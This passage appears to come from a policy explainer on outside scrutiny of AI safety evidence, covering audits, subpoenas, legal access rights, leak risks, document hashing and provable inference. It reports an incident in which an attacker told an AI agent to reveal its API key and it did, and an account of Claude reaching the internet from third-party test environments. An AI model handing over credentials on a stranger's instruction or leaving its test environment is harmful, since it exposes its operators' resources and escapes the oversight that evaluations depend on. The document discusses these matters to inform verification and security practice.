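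Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay. They also want an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. But the proposal would also impose much stricter rules on those organisations.

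According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its safety rules. Such an audit could confirm that a company had followed its own published framework without showing that the framework was any good.

### Full copies for the government

A government can obtain the full text without letting the company choose the reviewer. The EU's AI Office already receives nearly complete reports from companies that signed the Code of Practice. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed in the magazine *The Argument* that officials use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents.

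An official with investigative powers would list the documents the company must produce. The company could negotiate the list or ask a court to narrow it, and would then deliver the documents, often with conditions on who may read them. Officials could hire specialists to help, but the specialists would normally need permission to publish anything.

Alabama's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined "document" to include every version, draft or final, and any copies with notes on them. If a subpoena for a risk report used the same definition, it would cover the drafts too, so investigators could see whether the company had softened a claim before publication.

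The same subpoena shows how a broad demand can backfire. The eighth of its 16 requests asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The list could lead investigators to the best witnesses, but employees could also learn that writing down a doubt will put their name in a state investigation. Reviewers such as METR depend on people being frank. The attorney general could have asked for the concerns first and sought names only where a concern needed following up.

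Prosecutors also have different goals from researchers. They look for broken laws and may not care whether a company calculated its margin of error correctly. The public might learn nothing unless the case went to court. A subpoena is therefore better suited to settling a specific suspicion, such as whether a company knew of a dangerous result when it published a reassuring one.

### A legal right to ask

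Since October 2025, researchers have been able to use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to request internal data from search engines and online platforms, including social media, that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, or the platform's measures against those risks.

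If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously weaken its security or its protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. The platform must suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides. Under this procedure, Pfizer could not have turned down the Rennes team for lack of scientific merit.

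Another part of the article gives researchers access to a platform's public data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing that access, so companies have some reason to comply.

Article 40 was written for platforms and search engines, and it gives researchers no general right to the evidence in a risk report. Lawmakers could create such a right for AI. A researcher might then apply to the AI Office for the invented company's twenty scores and marking rules, and the company would have to explain how releasing them could hurt it. Developers would rely heavily on the trade-secret objection, so the right would help researchers little unless the regulator demanded explanations as specific as those the European Medicines Agency demands from drug companies.

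### The arrangements compared

Nobody has measured the leak risks or most of the costs below, so those two columns are rough judgements. For scale, METR said in late 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the researchers | What they see | What they may publish | Risk of leaks | Cost | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
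| Evidence portal | An independent panel | Test records, without the most dangerous text | Results, after a security check | Medium: many users, one copy | High to build, low per project | Not for AI |
| Deeper model access | The developer | Unreleased or unprotected models | Whatever the contract allows | High if someone steals the login details | Testers and computing time | For a few evaluators |
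| Embedded assessors | The developer | Internal systems, staff and documents | Findings, after redaction | Low for files, higher for what people remember | Probably millions of dollars a year per team | At Anthropic, after short pilots |
| Professional audit | Usually the company | More at each assurance level | A summary or redacted report | Low to medium | Similar or higher | Only at the lowest level |
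| Government copy or subpoena | Officials | Full documents | Often nothing | Depends on the agency | Staff and lawyers | Yes, in the EU and in one state's investigation |
| Legal right of access | A regulator | The data a project needs | Findings, free to read | Medium | A regulator's staff | For large platforms only |

Only the portal and the legal right take the choice of which researchers get access away from both the company and the state's police powers, and neither arrangement exists for AI safety evidence.

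### Keeping secrets when more people know them

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, and METR's experience shows where leaks are likely. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or can see its output. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

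METR trains new staff by asking them awkward questions in mock conversations. It also keeps a list of easy mistakes, such as putting a company's name in a calendar entry that appears on a screen outside the meeting room. Another is confirming that METR does *not* have access to a certain model, which helps a listener work out which ones it does have.

METR (2026) has since described two security incidents that these rules did not prevent. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the software, which an AI had largely written, silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and told one of the agents to reveal its API key, the password that programs use to reach a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access with the key.

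The key worked only for public models, so no secrets were lost. But METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and because the developer had donated the credits, which meant there was no bill or spending limit.

In May, attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that exposed unpublished data. The database behind it should have held nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some data from restricted models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

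In both cases, something was stored in the wrong place. Codenames and rules about conversation do little to prevent that, so METR has separated its public websites from its internal systems, added alerts for unusual spending and hired a security lead. Outsiders' test environments can also be a weak point. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three hacking incidents in which Claude reached the internet while working in or with a third party's environment.

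Each additional copy of a full safety report also raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each organisation holding a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year (an invented figure). If ten organisations hold copies and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With fifty copies it is 64%. Giving researchers access to a single shared copy avoids this increase, though a single store with many users is also a more attractive target.

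Charnock and colleagues think working on site allows stronger physical security, but acknowledge that visitors may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

Companies could also give each reviewer only the evidence their task requires. A statistician who checks the invented company's margin of error needs the twenty scores but not the 150 requests. A biologist who judges the requests doesn't need to know how the company trained the model. Somebody still has to see enough of the whole argument to notice gaps between the parts, but one or two people could do that.

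### Proving that a document hasn't changed

Cryptography offers an easy way to stop a company from secretly changing the version it keeps private. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

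A developer could publish the hash of its full risk report on the day it releases the redacted version. A court or outside reviewer that later received the full text could calculate its hash and compare the two. A match would show that the company had not changed the text since publication. This would strengthen California's rule that developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, because nobody outside the company can now tell whether the archived text is the original.

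Hashing alone may not hide a short secret, because readers can guess it. If a company hashed only a redacted estimate, and readers knew that it lay between 1.00 and 3.00, they could hash all 201 possible values and see which one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the secret before hashing it, and to reveal that string only with the secret. If a company did this separately for each redacted passage, it could release one passage two years later and prove that it was genuine while keeping the others hidden.

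Developers could also hash a test plan before running the test, to prove later that they had not changed the rules after seeing the result. But a company could secretly commit to ten plans and reveal only the one that worked best. The solution, as in drug research, is a public register that shows how many plans exist.

A matching hash proves only that the text is the same as the text that was originally hashed. The report could still contain many mistakes or omit the company's worst test result.

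### Proving which model gave an answer

Outsiders can't normally tell whether a company is still running the version of a model that it tested. The report on *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes this problem as solvable with current methods. If an auditor could prove which version was running, they would know when an old test result no longer applied.

Anthropic has built a prototype called FlashProve, which it describes in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It relies on a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which can keep some of the numbers in the calculation secret. The process has four steps:

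1. The company publishes a commitment to its model, which works like the hash of a document.
2. A user sends the model a question.
3. The company returns the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The main obstacle is cost. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If an ordinary answer costs 1 cent, the invented company's 3,000 test answers would cost $30 without proofs. With proofs, they would cost between $2,100 and $2,850, assuming the price rises with the overhead. A company could afford that for an important safety test but not for every customer's question.

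An earlier paper, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), applied such proofs to test results. It showed how a developer could prove that a secret model had produced its outputs on a given set of questions. The developer could package the proofs into a certificate for the score, so outsiders would not have to take the score on trust.

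Checking only a sample takes less work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices on the network that record what a company's computers are doing. The company is committed to those records before anyone decides which ones to inspect. Inspectors then pick some at random and repeat the calculations on isolated machines. If 1% of the records were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one record in a million were false, the sample would almost certainly miss it, so this method can catch widespread cheating but is poor at catching a single dangerous run.

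Some proof systems rely on elliptic curves. Matthew Prince told readers to assume that the December warning covered elliptic-curve cryptography and one other family. Anyone who wants proofs that will last should use a system based on other mathematics.

Even a perfect proof covers only what the company has committed to. The answer a customer receives also depends on hidden instructions, filters and software that may send a question to a different model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic had its model Fable handle certain questions about developing frontier AI differently, without showing users. After a public outcry, Anthropic made the change visible, and those questions now go to an older model. A proof covering only Fable's weights might not have revealed the original arrangement.

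### Why a proof can't show that an argument is sound

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with computer-checked proofs. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about one of them. They accepted that the proof was valid but disagreed about whether the formal statement meant what OpenAI said it meant.

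El Louadi separates three questions: whether each step of a proof follows from the last, whether the formal statement captures the intended problem, and whether the result matters. A computer can settle only the first. Software could check the ten proofs, which filled 20.6 megabytes, but a person had to read the 55.6 kilobytes of formal statements. That person had to be an expert because the statements contained 218 specially written definitions.

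Cryptography could also check only part of the invented safety argument. It could establish that the company set its test plan in advance, that the model it sells is the one it tested, and that this model gave the recorded answers. A biologist would still have to read the 150 requests to judge the assumption that they cover everything an attacker would need.
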